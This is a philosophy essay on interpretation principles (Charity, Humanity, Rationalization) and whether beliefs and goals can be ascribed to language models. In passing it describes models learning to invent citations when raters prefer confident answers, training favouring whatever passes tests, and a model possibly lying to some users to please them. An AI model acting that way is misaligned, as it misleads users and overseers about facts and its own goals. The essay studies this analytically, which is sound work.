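Grandy asked for similarity in the relations among beliefs, desires and the world, so the beliefs themselves can be very different from ours. A sailor who grew up hearing that whistling brings storms may be frightened when a passenger whistles. We don't share his belief, but we can see where he got it and why the whistling frightens him. Siantonas gives a contrasting example of a man who wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We can't tell what he will do next, or even whether he wants Leeds to win. Grandy thought that a translation that connected someone's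 beliefs and desires this strangely was useless for our purposes.

Grandy argues against maximizing truth with an example. Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man he is looking at appears to have a martini but is not a philosopher. A philosopher who does have a martini is in the garden, but Paul can't see him and doesn't know he is there. If we want Paul's remark to be true, we should say that he is talking about the man in the garden.

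Surely Paul is talking about the man in front of him and has made a mistake about that man. In Paul's place, we might easily have misjudged a stranger's profession, but we would have had no beliefs about a man we had never seen or heard of. Grandy concluded that it is better to ascribe "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth".

The truth is mysterious because nothing connects Paul to the garden. Grandy says that we all hold a causal theory of belief, on which people have beliefs about a particular thing only if it has affected them somehow, perhaps through a photograph or someone else's report. He went on to derive similar theories of knowledge and reference. The causal theory of belief gives Humanity some definite content, which it needs because "as similar to our own as possible" doesn't specify which similarities matter.

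The case is less damaging to Wilson's rule than it looks. Jackman, who defends a version of the rule, considers someone who feels drips from air conditioners and says it is raining. We could make her statement true by interpreting her word "rain" to include the drips. Jackman answers that charity applies to all of a speaker's commitments together, and that the ones she would be most reluctant to give up count for more.

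A similar answer is available for Paul. He would presumably also accept "I can see the man with the martini" and "He is in this room", and both are false if he means the man in the garden. So an interpreter who maximizes truth across everything Paul would say may well pick the right man. But they would pick him because that makes two of the three sentences true instead of one, which seems to be the wrong reason. The reason Paul's remark isn't about the man in the garden is that Paul knows nothing about him.

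### What Davidson already allowed

*Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language* (2008), a paper in the journal *Praxis*, accepts Grandy's criticism of Quine's principle but denies that it applies to Davidson's. The dates support this, since in 1973, the year of Grandy's article, Davidson was already telling interpreters to accept "intelligible error" and to allow that some kinds of mistake are likelier than others. He later added that disagreement about theoretical matters is easier to tolerate than disagreement about what is more evident. By 1984 he agreed with Lewis that charity should make a speaker intelligible and need not make the speaker agree with us. Getting a stranger's profession wrong is a very intelligible error, so Davidson's principle allows an interpreter to attribute it to Paul.

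Siantonas doubts that even Quine was a fair target, since Quine was worried about startling errors and a mistake about a stranger's profession is hardly startling. Grandy's case refutes a view closer to Wilson's rule, extended to a whole language and applied one sentence at a time.

Still, Davidson and Grandy excuse errors on different grounds. Davidson relied on what we know about how evidence supports belief, and called the method of interpretation "nothing but epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning". For him, a mistake is easy to accept if the speaker's evidence made it reasonable. Grandy asked only that the subject's attitudes be connected as ours are, and some of our connections are bad. We jump to conclusions, and we believe what we would like to be true. Grandy never listed the relations he had in mind, but his principle doesn't restrict them to rational ones.

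Davidson also kept a bias towards truth. Siantonas cites Davidson's suggestion that nobody has ever really believed that the earth is flat, because a person so badly wrong about the earth may not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that for a long time people had no good evidence against a flat earth, and that Aristotle argued against named opponents who believed in one. Under Humanity, their belief needs no reinterpretation, because we would probably have held it too in their position.

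Colin McGinn raised a more extreme case, a brain in a vat that receives all its experiences from electrodes. Whenever a particular electrode fires, a speech device attached to the brain produces "There is a round red thing before me." McGinn reads Davidson as committed to saying that the sentence is true and describes the electrode. He finds this incredible and says the brain has a false belief about a round red thing. It is not clear which side Grandy should take. In the brain's place, we would certainly think that something red was in front of us. But if beliefs can only be about things that have affected the believer, the brain cannot have a belief about a red thing, because only electrodes have affected it.

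The two principles also differ in what follows when an interpreter fails. For Davidson, charity is not optional, and *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) takes this as the main lesson of his work. If no interpretation reaches his minimum, we have no reason to say that the creature believes anything. Grandy called Humanity a pragmatic constraint on translation. If the best translation leaves the subject's attitudes too strange to follow, we can't use it for prediction, but the subject may still have beliefs. The difference matters a good deal for a subject that may not think like a person, but hardly at all for human speakers, because interpreting them almost never fails in this way.

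### Humanity and Lewis's Charity

Lewis's improved version of Charity supports the same interpretation of Paul as Humanity does. If we had seen and heard what Paul had, our own way of forming beliefs from evidence would have led us to the same mistake and to no beliefs about the garden. Karl made the same type of mistake when he formed a false belief about the time from the town's fast clock.

The principles differ when the evidence does not support the error. Suppose a gambler has watched a fair roulette wheel land on red six times in a row. He is now willing to risk £3 to win £2 on black, a bet worth taking only if the chance of black is above 0.6. The wheel has 18 black pockets out of 37, so the chance is about 0.49, as it was before the run of reds. Lewis's Charity counts against saying that he gives black a credence above 0.6, because he ought not to. Rationalization counts in favour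 of saying so, because it makes sense of the bet, and the interpreter has to weigh the two principles against each other. An interpreter who follows Humanity does not face this conflict, because people often think that black is due after a run of reds, and so the gambler's belief is one to expect.

Humanity can also count against ascribing true beliefs. Imagine a subject who is never misled by runs of luck and who knows the product of any two nine-digit numbers at a glance. An interpreter who follows Charity would readily credit the subject with these true beliefs. But people don't work like that, so an interpreter who follows Humanity should look for another explanation of the answers, such as a hidden calculator. If the subject really is that good at arithmetic, the interpreter who follows Humanity will be wrong.

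It is hard to say how far apart this leaves Lewis and Grandy. Lewis's inductive method has to yield roughly the beliefs we actually have, and some of those are no better than the gambler's. If Elliott is right that Lewis never expected more than approximate rationality, the two views are closer still. But Lewis did say that Karl should believe what he *ought* to believe, so Lewis's interpreter tolerates the gambler's error, while an interpreter following Humanity predicts it.

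### What the subject ought to believe and what we would believe

Daniel Dennett drew the general distinction at the end of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We follow a normative principle when we ascribe the attitudes a subject ought to have in its circumstances, and a projective principle when we ascribe the attitudes we suppose we would have in them. Lewis's Charity is mainly normative and Humanity is projective. Crude charity doesn't quite fit either description, since under it we ascribe the beliefs we actually have, in our own circumstances.

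A normative standard can be more or less demanding. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, find four requirements in Dennett's work. A subject's beliefs must be mostly true and mostly coherent, it must mostly want what would be good for it, and it must believe everything that follows from anything it believes. Dennett meant the last requirement as an idealization, and no human comes close to meeting it. Anyone who met it and believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has yet proved. A student who accepts the axioms but can't see that a theorem follows falls short of this normative standard. The same student is normal by a projective standard, and an interpreter using that standard should expect the gap.

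Projection has trouble when the subject can think things that the interpreter can't. Fodor and Lepore take the projective view to be, roughly, that when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", he means that John is in a state that would normally make Smith say "It's raining". They then imagine Smith's three-year-old hearing him talk about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone from sentences whose truth also depends on the world. It occurs to the child that Smith has beliefs about this that the child doesn't understand and couldn't express.

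The child is right. But on the projective view, the child's thought contradicts itself because it implies that Smith is in a state that would make the child say things the child can't say. Fodor and Lepore object that this view absurdly makes what someone can believe depend on what their interpreter can say.

This is a good objection to projection as an account of what it is to have a belief. Grandy can escape it by treating Humanity as a practical constraint, but the objection still shows a limit of his method. An interpreter can't imagine having a belief they are unable to form, so they will either leave it out or substitute the nearest belief they can form.

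It is also unclear what "in its place" means. To put ourselves in Paul's place, we imagine standing where he stands and having heard what he has heard, but we keep our own memory, attention and habits of reasoning because we assume that his are much the same. If the subject's are different, we have to decide how much of our own to keep. If we keep all of it, we will predict the mistakes a human would make. To replace everything that differs, we would already need to know how the subject thinks, and we would then learn nothing from projection.

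### One wrong answer

Suppose a shop answers customers' questions by text, and we don't know whether a person, a program or something else writes the replies. We do know what the writer has seen: a price list that gives the price of a coat as £100, and two later notices of a 20% price rise in March and a 20% price cut in June. The £100 is a misprint for £200, which we know but the writer has no way of knowing. A customer asks what the coat costs now, and the reply is "£100".

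The correct answer is £192, because £200 plus 20% is £240, and £240 less 20% is £192. The same steps applied to the misprinted £100 give £120 and then £96. If we apply each principle on its own, we get four different verdicts.

| Principle | What the writer believes the coat costs | Why the writer put "£100" |
|---|---|---|
| Crude charity | £192, as we do | It was a slip, or "£100" means something unusual in these messages |
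| Lewis's Charity | £96, as the writer's evidence supports | It was a slip, or there was some reason not to say "£96" |
| Rationalization | Any amount, given a suitable desire | It served a purpose, such as informing the customer or overcharging by £4 |
| Humanity | £100 | The writer assumed, as people often do, that 20% up and 20% down cancel out |

Crude charity does worst here because it ascribes a true belief that the writer could not have acquired, as the garden reading does with Paul. Lewis's Charity allows for the false starting price, because the list was misleading, but not for the faulty arithmetic, while Humanity allows for both. Rationalization alone does not settle which belief the writer has, because a writer who thinks that the coat costs £100 and wants to be helpful would give the same answer as one who has worked out that it costs £96 and wants an extra £4 for the shop.

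Lewis meant interpreters to use his principles together. An interpreter who combined Charity with Rationalization might well conclude, as one using Humanity would, that the writer is helpful and bad at percentages.

A second question would test that verdict. Suppose another coat is on the list at £100, and the notices say that its price rose by 20% and then fell by 50%. A writer who calculates correctly will answer £60. One who thinks that a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out is probably adding the percentages, and should arrive at a 30% cut and answer £70. If the answer is £100 again, the writer may be copying the price from the list and ignoring the notices. In that case, the first answer would not have come from a mistake about percentages, although it looked exactly like one that people make.

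## Whether the reasons for these principles hold for neural networks

People often get muddled about percentages, so an interpreter has good reason to suspect that muddle if a person wrote the shop's reply. To suspect the same of a language model, the interpreter needs another reason, or at least evidence that this one still applies.

Philosophers have defended the principles of interpretation on four grounds. Some hold that the principles are part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Others defend them as an uncertain assumption based on experience of people, as the way we predict one another, or as what we should expect of evolved creatures. These philosophers mostly had people and animals in mind, so we need to check each defence again for trained networks.

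### Part of what belief is

Lewis's own defence of Charity and Rationalization comes from his view that folk psychology partly defines belief and desire:

- A system's inner states are beliefs and desires only if they more or less conform to the principles.
- This system has beliefs and desires.
- So its states more or less conform to the principles.

Since this is a definition, it applies to anything, and no experiment on a network could refute it. But whether a given network has beliefs and desires is an empirical question, as Lewis thought it was even for people. If nothing in Karl comes close enough to fitting the definition, he has no beliefs or desires to interpret.

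For a network, then, the argument shows only that if the network has beliefs and desires, they roughly conform to the principles. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is pursuing a goal can't start by assuming that it is a rational agent, because that is part of what the audit is meant to find out. Finding some set of attitudes that makes the model's outputs rational doesn't help much either, because an interpreter can do this for anything, as the case of the option-fatalist showed. The auditor needs an interpretation that also predicts what the model will do after receiving new evidence.

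The definition also leaves open how much of each principle a believer has to satisfy. Chalmers discusses the belief-desire-action principle, on which a system that wants something will do what it believes will bring that thing about. He thinks this is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire, so AI systems should obey some version of it even if much of human psychology doesn't carry over to them. This is a weak form of Rationalization. Even a thermostat loosely conforms to it when it registers 60 degrees, has a target of 70 and turns on the heating. More systems satisfy a weaker principle, so we learn less about a system when someone tells us that it has a goal.

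Davidson tied belief to truth as well as to action. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote his claim that belief is "in its nature veridical". He thought that error is possible only against a background of widespread success, which is why he doubted that anyone ever believed the earth was flat. If Davidson is right, a network with false beliefs about a subject also has many true ones. But nobody can use his argument to defend a particular answer, because it doesn't show which of the network's beliefs are true.

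The principle of humanity gets little support of this kind, since nothing in the idea of belief seems to require a believer to expect black after six reds. Someone might reply that Lewis took his definition from an everyday theory about people, and that people do make such mistakes. Chalmers considers a similar worry, that having a belief depends on details of human cognition that scientists may not have discovered yet. He says that on this view, Martians who seemed to have beliefs might not have any, and he doubts that the word "belief" is tied so closely to human cognition. If it is, we can define a more general attitude that isn't.

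Grace Helton proposes a condition on belief that language models may not satisfy. She argues that you ought to give up a belief when you meet strong evidence against it. Since you can only be obliged to do what you are able to do, a belief has to be something you can give up. A model's weights are frozen during a conversation, so perhaps what they store isn't belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models do learn from the text in front of them. For example, a model will often do better at giving Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that this kind of learning has many features of updating by the rules of probability.

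This reply defends the claim that a model has active thoughts during a conversation, but leaves it doubtful whether its weights store beliefs. This matters for Charity because Lewis's version requires a method that leads from the subject's evidence to its beliefs, and when a model's weights are frozen, we can observe such a method only within a conversation.

### A bet about silliness

Quine's advice to suspect the translation before the speaker assumes that people seldom say glaringly silly things and mean them, and that translators make mistakes fairly often. This is reasoning about probabilities, and it works for any subject if we know the rates. Suppose speakers sincerely say something absurd once in every 1,000 remarks, translators get one remark in 50 wrong, and one in ten of these mistranslations sounds absurd. In 100,000 remarks, about 200 absurdities will come from mistranslation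 and about 98 from the speakers, so mistranslation accounts for about two-thirds of them.

Now suppose that a language model writes something absurd in one remark out of 50. Readers misunderstand its ordinary English only once in 1,000 remarks, and again one misreading in ten sounds absurd. In 100,000 remarks, about 10 absurdities will come from misreadings and about 1,998 from the model. A reader who followed Quine's advice and blamed each absurdity on a misreading would be wrong about 199 times out of 200.

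I made these figures up, and a strong model may well be silly less often than a person on many subjects. But Quine relied on a rate he knew from a lifetime among people, who are built and brought up in much the same way. With a network, we have to measure the rate, and it may change with the model, the topic and the wording of the question.

It is also harder to say what counts as *glaringly* silly. Davidson's interpreter can use Kurt's "Es regnet" as evidence because both of them are standing in the same rain and can hardly fail to notice it. A chatbot and its user share very little except the conversation. Even that reaches the model as tokens, so the spelling of a word may be obvious to the user but much harder for the model to detect.

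Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens who have perfect memories but are bad at understanding one another. The aliens notice that humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago and conclude that humans have no minds. Cappelen and Dever tell the story to show that poor performance isn't evidence that a system has no mind. It also shows why we can't rely on our own sense of what is obvious to predict which mistakes a very different system will avoid.

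### Ourselves as the model

Grandy held that we predict other people by using ourselves as the model, and that this works only if their attitudes are connected much as ours are. He concluded that we should prefer interpretations that connect their attitudes in that way.

The conclusion follows only if those we interpret really are much like us. With people, we can add that premise, which is so familiar that it hardly needs saying. A tourist whose only map is of Paris can find the way only if the city is Paris, but that doesn't give the tourist a reason to think the city is Paris.

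We also have other ways to predict what a network will do. Researchers who have the weights can run a copy on the message they are worried about. They can't do this for every situation the model will meet, and Chalmers argues that a prediction from the algorithm alone doesn't tell us why the system acted and may miss general patterns. So it can still be useful to ascribe beliefs and goals. We can do this without using our imaginations by following Dennett's method, which is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This method uses something like Charity and Rationalization, but not Humanity.

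DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, suggests that humans probably evolved the ability to infer mental states to keep track of other humans, whose brains are like their own, and that it is reliable for this purpose. He thinks it misfires when language models trigger it. He cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people came to see more agency in ChatGPT after as few as three exposures to its output. The impression of a mind may therefore reflect the readers more than the model.

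Still, language models learned from text that people wrote, which gives us a reason to apply Humanity to them that we wouldn't have with Martians. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asking it to describe Lu. It may answer that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could have predicted most of this by supposing that the model believes what we told it and has the usual beliefs about professors. The method can work even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge.

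This is good evidence that what the model writes about professors is coherent in the way people's beliefs about professors are, but weaker evidence about the model's own goals or the mistakes it will make. A model can also write a convincing murderer, whose beliefs and desires will be connected as a human's are. If the resemblance comes from the training text, I expect it to be less reliable where later training has rewarded behaviour that isn't much like anything in that text.

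### What training selects for

Dennett thought that evolution gives us a reason to expect animals to have mostly true beliefs and mostly sensible desires:

- Natural selection shaped the way the subject forms its beliefs and desires.
- Animals leave more descendants if their beliefs are true and they want what is good for them.
- So the subject's beliefs are mostly true, and it mostly wants what is good for it.

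Stephen Stich objected that selection can favour false beliefs when the opposite error would be deadly. For example, an animal that avoids any food it ate shortly before falling ill might end up avoiding 20 foods, only one of which is poisonous. If missing out on a harmless food reduces its fitness by 1 unit and eating the poison reduces it by 100, the animal loses 19 units by avoiding all 20 foods and 100 by eating them all. Selection favours the animal that avoids them all, although it seems to be wrong about 19 of them.

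Dennett's defenders can answer that the animal may instead give each food a 1 in 20 chance of being poisonous, which is exactly right. Avoiding a food is then sensible, because it has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 5 for eating it. But selection acts on what the animal does, and the animal would avoid the food with either set of beliefs.

For a network, we have to ask what training selects for instead. In pretraining, the answer is accurate prediction of the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. Suppose that 70% of the sentences in the training text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and the other 30% continue with "Canberra". Developers usually measure a model's error by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Treating each city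 as a single token, a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of *p* and "Canberra" the rest has an average error of

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The average error is lowest, at about 0.61, when *p* is 0.7. It would be about 3.23 for a model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99, so training would push that model towards the popular mistake.

But knowing the facts often helps a model predict text. A model that has learned some physics will be better at predicting a physics textbook, and a model that knows both the real capital and which kinds of writer get it wrong will do better than one that has learned only the overall percentages. So Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training a model to predict text indirectly selects for the ability to keep track of the world.

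They cite several experiments. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. At first it memorized the answers, getting every training example right and most new ones wrong. After 10,000 passes through the data it had learned a general method, and it then lost what it had memorized. A network trained on Othello played just as well in games that started with one of the four possible opening moves, even though all such games had been left out of its training. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process, and the networks' activations came to mirror what an ideal reasoner would believe about the state of that process.

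These results are striking, but the data in each case came from a single consistent source. The sums were all correct and the games all followed the rules, so matching the data never meant departing from the truth. Human writing, however, is full of mistakes, lies and fiction. I think training gives us good reason to believe that a capable language model has a lot of accurate information, but less reason to trust any particular sentence it writes.

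When people rank a model's answers during posttraining, training favours the answers they prefer, which will be the true ones only to the extent that raters can tell which are true. If raters score a confident answer with an invented citation higher than "I don't know", the model will learn to invent citations. When a program checks the answers instead, as when code is run against tests, training favours whatever passes.

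The argument is even weaker for desires. An animal that wants food and safety has an advantage over one that doesn't, but nothing is obviously good for a network in the way that food and safety are good for an animal. Training reinforces behaviour that gets high scores, whatever goal, if any, produces it. So the selective defence gives us some reason to expect a model to behave competently in situations like those it trained on, but no reason to ascribe good values to it.

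Some philosophers give selection a bigger role. On teleosemantic theories, an inner state represents whatever selection shaped it to track, and Goldstein and Levinstein think training is the right sort of process. If they are correct, a network's training helps determine what its states represent, which might not be what the developers intended. If training favoured a state because it tracked what raters liked, the state represents what raters like, even if everyone hoped it would represent the truth.

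### Do networks have attitudes at all?

The constitutive defence holds up better for neural networks than the other defences do, but it applies to a network only if the network has beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about whether networks have them.

Lederman and Mahowald argue for interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it does. They judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how many different circumstances it covers and how easy the predictions are to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to fall is a poor explanation, because we can't tell when the apple has this desire except by watching it fall. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but we would predict its replies and failures better by treating it as a lookup table.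 An explanation of a modern language model's behaviour in terms of its weights and training data would be accurate but far too hard to use. The hypothesis that the model believes, for example, that Lu is a professor is easy to use, and its predictions are mostly accurate.

These principles don't require a model to get everything right. We can't explain shivering or slips of the tongue by what people want, but people still have desires. If a model contradicted itself enough about Lu, it would have no beliefs about Lu, and if it did this on every subject, it would have no beliefs at all. Lederman and Mahowald don't say how much contradiction would rule out beliefs.

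Lederman and Mahowald also asked a model for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, and it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". A model could copy an existing name as a photocopier does, but nobody had used this name for Robespierre before. On a standard theory, you can introduce a name only if you intend to refer to someone by it. So anyone who thinks that models have no intentions must either deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone or adopt a different theory of names. Lederman and Mahowald consider this some evidence that models have attitudes. They don't think that having attitudes would make models conscious or especially clever, since on many views spiders and fish have attitudes too.

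Other interpretationists build rationality into the definition of having beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Goldstein and Lederman, who say that a system has certain beliefs and desires just when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them *and is rational*. If that is right, some form of Rationalization applies to every system with attitudes, but we still have to check whether the predictions succeed. Smolin and Wilder find that describing models as having beliefs is useful for highly capable models and less useful for weaker ones.

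Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but aren't sure that models have stable enough dispositions to act to count as having desires. In support of desires, they cite Mei and colleagues, who had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the other role. They also discuss coding agents, which can break a large task into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. But these agents get their goals from a user's prompt and often start a session with no memory of earlier ones. Their behaviour may also come from competing tendencies rather than a settled ranking of goals.

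They worry most that a model may behave very differently after a small change in the wording of a prompt. One possible answer is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it is lying to some of them. The second answer keeps Rationalization but gives up the assumption that the model says what it believes. I find it too easy as it stands, since any reply would please some user. It would be more convincing if the supposed goal let us predict which users would get which replies.

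Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They start with what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers our questions. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They add that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions require goals. They claim that it is reasonable to rely on these connections unless we have strong evidence to the contrary, not that the connections hold by definition.

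They imagine someone called Adam, who accepts that Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They think Adam needs a reason to treat Claude differently from people, since he treats correct answers from people as evidence of knowledge.

Adam does have a reason, since we learned to connect answering with knowing by dealing with people. Quine's rate of silliness raised the same problem. Cappelen and Dever can reply that if Claude knows some geography, that explains why it keeps getting the answers right and lets us expect more right answers. I think that is a good reply, but it depends on the predictions coming true, so we again need the standards that Lederman and Mahowald use. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, Humanity may still fail, because they allow that models may reason badly where we reason well and may have thoughts that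 no human could have.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes the more moderate position that ascribing consciousness to a language model requires more caution than ascribing beliefs and desires, because consciousness is a more demanding concept.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests a way to proceed without settling the dispute. A system has a *quasi-belief* that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme". Quasi-desires work the same way. An interpretationist would say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers points out that most philosophers disagree, and he offers it only as a definition of "quasi-belief". He admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them about the layout of the flat if it has a map.

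Congdon (2025) argues in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute. Even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to. And if you tell a language model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs change at once, which makes them look more like predictions about a text than a state of mind. I don't think this makes the idea useless, since a quasi-belief that lasts for one conversation can still help us predict the rest of that conversation.

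The word "appropriate" raises a bigger problem. By Lewis's Charity alone, the writer in the shop believes the coat costs £96, but by Humanity the writer believes it costs £100. Calling these quasi-beliefs lets us avoid arguing about whether the writer has a mind, but we still don't know which of the two to ascribe.

DeVita would rather avoid psychological words altogether. He argues that "believes" and "wants" suggest that an AI system has the same kinds of states as living things, and so interpretationists ascribe too much. He finds quasi-beliefs hollow. His alternative is the cognitive graph, a diagram that shows how a system gets from a query, through the information it has stored, to an output. There are different graphs for different states:

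- In a K-state, which replaces knowledge, the system narrows down the possible answers to a single one, which is true.
- In a B-state, which replaces belief, it gives the possible answers degrees of certainty between 0 and 1.
- In a D-state, which replaces desire, it ranks the possible answers by how well they serve some goal and gives the one at the top.

The new terms may prevent some confusion, but they don't help us work out what a system wants. To draw a D-state for the model that reports faults in its code, we would first have to answer our original question of whether it ranks its options by how much they help the user or by the rating it expects. DeVita leaves experimenters to connect his graphs to real systems, and they will need a way to choose between graphs that predict the same outputs.

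### Less and less like us

Stich gave a reason to think that some of these questions have no definite answer. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), he defended a version of the projective view, on which a subject believes something if it is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say it. States can be similar in what causes them, in what they lead the subject to do and in what else the subject believes. These similarities occur together in subjects a lot like us, but a subject unlike us can have some without the others. Whether it "believes" something then depends on which similarities we happen to care about.

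His best-known example is an elderly woman, Mrs. T, who had lost much of her memory. She would still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she could no longer say what an assassination was or whether McKinley was dead. It seems wrong to say she believed he had been assassinated, but it is hard to say when she stopped believing it.

Something similar can happen with a language model. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed part of a model so that it said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model also gave some of the answers that follow from this, such as telling people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence that began "Rome has a tower called".

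A person who gave that travel advice sincerely would have no trouble with the sentence. So if we say the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and expect its beliefs to be connected like ours, we will predict the advice correctly but not the model's handling of the sentence. If we say it doesn't believe this, we will have trouble explaining the advice. We could make better predictions from a list of the prompts that do and don't bring out the change, but it wouldn't describe anything we would ordinarily call a belief.

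## How far trained systems behave as rational agents

To infer a system's goals from its behavior, an interpreter has to assume something about how well the system pursues them. Suppose a woman loses a game of chess to her young nephew. She may be a strong player who let him win, or a weak player who was trying to beat him. Her moves fit both accounts, so an observer needs some prior view of her skill to choose between them.

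Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in how a machine could learn what humans want, but their proof applies to any agent with a fixed rule of behaviour.

### One policy, many goals

In their model, an agent has two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent is after. (It need not match the reward that an algorithm uses in training.) A planner p represents how the agent gets from R to behaviour, including its foresight, its biases and its mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, which picks one action in every situation:

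p(R) = π

The interpreter knows π and has to work out p and R. Imagine a robot that always carries dirty cups to the kitchen. At least three pairs explain everything it does:

- Each step of the job has a reward of 1 and any other action has 0. The planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- Each step of the job has a reward of −1 and any other action has 0. The planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
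- Every action has a reward of 0. The planner produces the steps of the job whatever the reward is.

So the robot may love tidying, hate it or not care. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because we can always suppose that the planner ignores the reward. This makes it hard to help the agent. Whatever someone does to help, there is a compatible reward function under which they fall short of the best they could have done by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

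Here an interpreter can offset a change in the agent's desires with a change in its competence, whereas both accounts of the woman with the sage took her to be rational and offset a change in her desires with a change in her beliefs. Observing the agent for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's interpreter already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Lewis's requirement of fit excludes the robot that hates tidying, but only because behaviour must have the highest expected value to fit. The requirement allows ties, so a robot that is indifferent to every outcome satisfies it whatever it does.

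### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot that hates tidying and always does what it hates is not absurdly complicated, though it may seem so. They measure the complexity of a pair, here the robot's preferences and how it acts on them, by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Any program for a pair (p, R) is almost a program for π, since running p on R gives π. So no pair can be much simpler than π. But each of the robot's three pairs adds only a line or two to a program for π. For the third, that line is "ignore the reward and do what π does". All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation of the robot can be.

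We can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite either. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and adding two minus signs to a program for one pair turns it into a program for the other.

The proof assumes that the policy is deterministic and that the interpreter knows it completely, along with how the environment responds to each action. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which operations such as adding the minus signs never lengthen a program by more than a small amount c. Otherwise someone could design a language in which the pair we were hoping for is the single character "0". How small c has to be is a matter of judgement. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference.

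Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured, but did not prove, that for human beings the intended pair, with recognizable desires and biases, is more complex than the silly ones. The intended pair would have to specify, for instance, how much seeing an irrelevant number shifts the price someone offers for chocolate, and why it shifts their price for wine less. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so π alone doesn't determine which ones are.

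A trained system may be easier to describe. For example, "wants to win and looks eight moves ahead" might fully describe some chess program. But the proof still applies to that program, so wanting to win can at best tie with wanting to lose when the two explanations are compared on simplicity.

Looking inside an agent can help us tell what it wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, which Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting as if he has that pair, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it stays in when that chance is high or low. But we would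 have to know which variable represents her chance of winning, and a network's activations aren't labelled.

### Noisy choices

Real agents don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so researchers usually assume that better options are more likely, not certain. With two options, a common rule is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−b·d))

where P is the probability of choosing an option, d is how much more reward it brings than the alternative, and b is the agent's degree of rationality. If b is 0, the agent tosses a coin. If b is large, it nearly always takes the better option, and if b is negative, it tends to take the worse one.

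Suppose a language model can either fix some code or write a poem, and it fixes the code 88% of the time.

| b | d | P | What the model is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | Slightly prefers code and chooses fairly reliably |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | Prefers code more strongly and chooses less reliably |
| −2 | −1 | 0.88 | Prefers poems and tends to choose what it likes less |

The data fix only the product of b and d, which is 2 in every row. Offering the model more tasks doesn't separate the two. A model with a b of 1 that values code, poems and sorting lists at 3, 1 and 0 will choose each task exactly as often as one with a b of 2 that values them at 1.5, 0.5 and 0, or one with a b of −1 that values them at −3, −1 and 0.

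If we assume that b can't be negative, the model must prefer code. If we also fix a scale for the rewards, only one value of b is left. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, make both assumptions when they infer models' preferences from how they play economic games. They require b to be at least 0 and the sizes of a model's weights on money, equality and the environment to add up to 1.

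Utility has no natural unit, so the first two rows of the table describe the same model in different units. The scale matters only when we compare systems. If a second model fixes the code only 73% of the time, its b·d is 1, and we can't tell whether it cares less about code or chooses less reliably.

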